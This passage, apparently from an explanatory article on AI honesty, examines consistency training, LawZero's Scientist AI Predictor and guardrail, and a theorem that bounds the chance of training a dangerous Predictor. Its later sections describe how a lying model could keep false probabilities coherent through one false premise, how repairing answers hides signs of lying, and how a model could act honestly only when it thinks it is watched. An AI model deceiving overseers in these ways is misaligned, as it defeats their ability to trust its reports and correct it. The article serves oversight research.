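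The models chose actions that conflicted with the probabilities they had just given, and they changed those probabilities when the payoffs appeared, even though the evidence about the student was the same. The researchers then trained each model to repeat the probability it had given before seeing any payoffs, and to choose the action that probability implied. This made the models substantially more consistent, including on subjects and payoff descriptions that were not in the training data.

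Such training can make a report of the model's belief true by making the model act on it. It doesn't make the reported probability more accurate, because the training target was the model's own earlier answer. The training also teaches this behaviour in a recognisable format, so an overseer should test whether the model acts on its reports in other formats too.

### Scientist AI: separating claims from facts

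With Scientist AI, LawZero instead tries to train a system that never acquires a motive to misreport. LawZero founder Yoshua Bengio and 15 co-authors describe the design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Its core is a Predictor that takes a statement and a context and returns a probability.

The paper calls the Predictor honest if its answers approximate what a Bayesian reasoner would conclude from the data, whatever effects the answers may have. Honesty in this sense depends on whether a report matches the evidence rather than the system's belief, and an honest Predictor can still be wrong.

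Before the Predictor trains on ordinary text, software turns each text into a record of what its source said and when. The paper's example is a record that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. Whether the Earth really accelerates upward is an unobserved variable, and the Predictor has to infer its probability. Only direct measurements, the results of running code and proven statements count as facts in the training data.

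Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.2, and an author would publish it with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.1 if it is false. Once the author has published it, the probability that it is true is

**(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.6.**

The Predictor should give "the author published this claim" a probability of 1 and "this claim is true" a probability of 0.6. If the method works, it would also handle Dragonevskiy's case of two authors who disagree about whether the Amazon or the Nile is longer. The Predictor would separate what each author says from which river is longer, and its probability for the latter would stay the same however formally the user asks.

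The training objective is smallest only when every answer equals the Bayesian posterior, which is the prior updated on the whole dataset. An exact posterior is coherent because it is a single joint distribution. A real Predictor only approximates it, so according to the paper, its quick, direct answers will sometimes be incoherent. For a more careful answer, a second component, the Explainer, proposes statements that might help, such as the steps of a proof or the reliability of a witness. The Predictor estimates the probability of each statement and the probability of the answer given that statement, and the system averages over the statements. The system can show the user these statements as its explanation.

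Direct and assembled answers agree when the law of total probability holds, which is what Potash tested. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 came close to agreement without this kind of training, so agreement would not distinguish a Scientist AI from an ordinary model. The difference would have to come from the data and from what the training rewards.

### Training that ignores the effects of deployment

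A forecast can cause the event it predicts, as when a prediction that a bank will fail scares customers into withdrawing their money. Developers who kept whichever version of a model had the best record after release would favour versions whose forecasts make themselves come true. Scientist AI rules this out by not letting any part of training, including the choice of which saved version to keep, depend on what happens when people use the answers. The Predictor still learns to forecast the effects of its own answers, and developers may add observations made after release to the data for a later training run.

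The formal version of this rule relies on symmetry. In one of the paper's examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and a forecast of "up" makes "up" more likely. The prior stays the same if up and down are swapped, so a Predictor with the required symmetry must treat the two directions as mirror images. It can't steer the number to +5 from both sides, because it would have to steer towards −5 in the same way. The rule doesn't prevent it from steering the number to 0, however, because the swap leaves 0 in place.

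Separate code withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it, rather than giving no answer, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by at least a threshold amount.

A single probability can hide the fact that one plausible theory predicts a high chance of harm. For example, if three theories have posterior probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and give chances of harm of 1%, 2% and 50%, the weighted average is about 6%. That answer is coherent, but it doesn't show that one theory gives a 50% chance. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) proposed a more cautious rule, which uses the chance of harm from the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and chance of harm. In this example, that is the third theory, so the rule gives 50%. They proved that, with enough independent data, the true theory's chance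 of harm is no higher than the rule's figure, provided that the true theory is among the candidates.

### The argument from coordinated errors

A Predictor that understated harm would defeat the guardrail, since the guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates. The Scientist AI paper argues that training is very unlikely to produce one. It considers harms that take many steps, such as an AI's escape from human oversight. To let such a plan through, the Predictor would have to understate the danger on many queries in a way that fits together. Among Predictors with the same training loss, few would make exactly those errors, and training has no signal that favours those few. The main theorem puts this as

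**P(training yields a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.**

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of loss before training starts, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

To suggest how small R might be, the paper uses a hypothetical guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, with 100 critical turns in each user's conversations. If 1% of Predictors wrongly approve any given turn and the errors are independent, the share that approve all 10,000 is 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper offers this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

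That figure is tiny almost entirely because the errors are treated as independent, but a single learned habit could cause all of them. A Predictor that rated any politely worded message as safe might approve all 10,000 turns. If one Predictor in a million had that habit, R would be at least about one in a million. According to the paper's appendix, the rarity can collapse if dangerous errors line up with directions in which Predictors vary widely without changing their loss.

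This objection is serious because training a language model on a few harmful examples can make it misbehave broadly. A defender could reply that such models first learned to imitate people, including malicious ones. Scientist AI is meant to avoid that by treating what people say as evidence, and its Predictor would not start from a pretrained language model. The paper reports no experiment that would settle the matter.

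The theorem takes a few lines of algebra once someone grants a limit on C, so the case depends on its premises. The main ones are these:

- The prior gives some weight to a correct causal model of the world, and nobody has chosen the data to manipulate the result.
- Software can reliably separate claims from facts. The paper lists requirements for this software but gives no finished algorithm.
- With enough data and computation, the Predictor approaches the posterior and understands statements as people intend them.
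- The guardrail would be safe even with the exact posterior, although many answers that are acceptable one at a time could add up to serious harm.

Nobody can calculate C or R directly in practice. Red-teamers could show that R is not small by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar loss, but failing to find them would not confirm that R is small.

The paper acknowledges that it doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation, deliberate misuse, agents built on top of the Predictor, or groups of interacting Predictors. It also acknowledges that the data may not reveal a hazard, in which case even the exact posterior would miss it, and that the network might hold knowledge it can't express in the Explainer's statements. It argues that such hidden knowledge is dangerous only if it leads to coordinated errors, so the argument again depends on C and R.

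### Is a coherent lie harder to keep up?

Part of the case for Scientist AI is that a false answer has to be consistent with many other answers. How much this helps depends on what the overseer can check independently. Suppose a model assigns a 20% chance to a serious accident at a chemical plant but reports 1%. The accident is much more likely if a certain valve fails.

| Question | Model's credence | A lie about the consequences | A lie about the valve as well |
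|---|---|---|---|
| The valve fails | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Accident, if the valve fails | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Accident, if it doesn't | 0.04 | 0.0033 | 0.0017 |
| Accident | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

All three sets of answers are coherent, apart from rounding, so comparing the answers within each set exposes neither lie. But a coherent lie about one probability restricts the answers to related questions, so the overseer can rule out more lies by checking more of those answers against evidence. An engineer who knows from maintenance records that the valve fails a quarter of the time can reject the last column. If the valve fails with probability 0.25 and an accident has probability 0.01, the chance of an accident after a failure can't be more than 0.04, but test data might show that it is higher.

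A capable model can keep a false account consistent with little effort. It can adopt one false premise, such as that a backup system always works, and answer every question as if it were true. Probabilities conditioned on a single premise are automatically coherent. Answers from separate sessions can also be consistent without shared memory, as long as each session adopts the same premise. Potash's two most coherent models also reasoned the least, which suggests that consistency takes them little effort. However, those models were answering normally, and a test of deliberate lies could give different results.

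Most methods for making answers coherent would also help a model that lies keep its answers consistent. In a probabilistic program, the model has to falsify only one line, and the inference engine makes every answer consistent with it. A reviewer who knows the plant could see the false line and object to it, but an omitted cause is harder to notice. If the model understates a risk, a constraint layer makes its other answers agree with the understatement, and there is no line of code for a reviewer to inspect.

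Repairing a model's answers can hide evidence that it lied carelessly. Suppose the model gives an accident a probability of 0.01 but truthfully gives "no accident" 0.80, so the sum is 0.19 too low. Least squares changes the answers to 0.105 and 0.895, which halves the error in the accident's probability but removes the sign that something was wrong. Training for coherence goes further, because it teaches the model to avoid inconsistent answers in the first place. Unrepaired answers from separate sessions give an overseer the best chance of catching a weak or careless liar, but that chance shrinks as models become more consistent.

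Scientist AI would make the false premise explicit if the deception passed through the Explainer, because the Predictor would have to state a high probability that the backup works. Training would then penalise that answer to the extent that the data contradict it. Here too, the correction would come from the evidence about the backup, and coherence would only extend it to the question about accidents.

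Actions are harder to fake than reports because acting on a false probability can lead to losses. A model that reports a 1% risk but acts on 20% might pay for extra inspections or keep its own work away from the plant. To hide the mismatch, it would have to act as though the risk were 1% and go without those precautions. Yamin and colleagues warn that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could still pass their tests while misreporting. It would need to act consistently with its reports only when it thought someone was watching, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* cites evidence that some models can recognise a test and change their behaviour. Comparing reports with actions is therefore most informative when the decisions come from ordinary work, where the stakes are real and the model has no sign that it is being tested.
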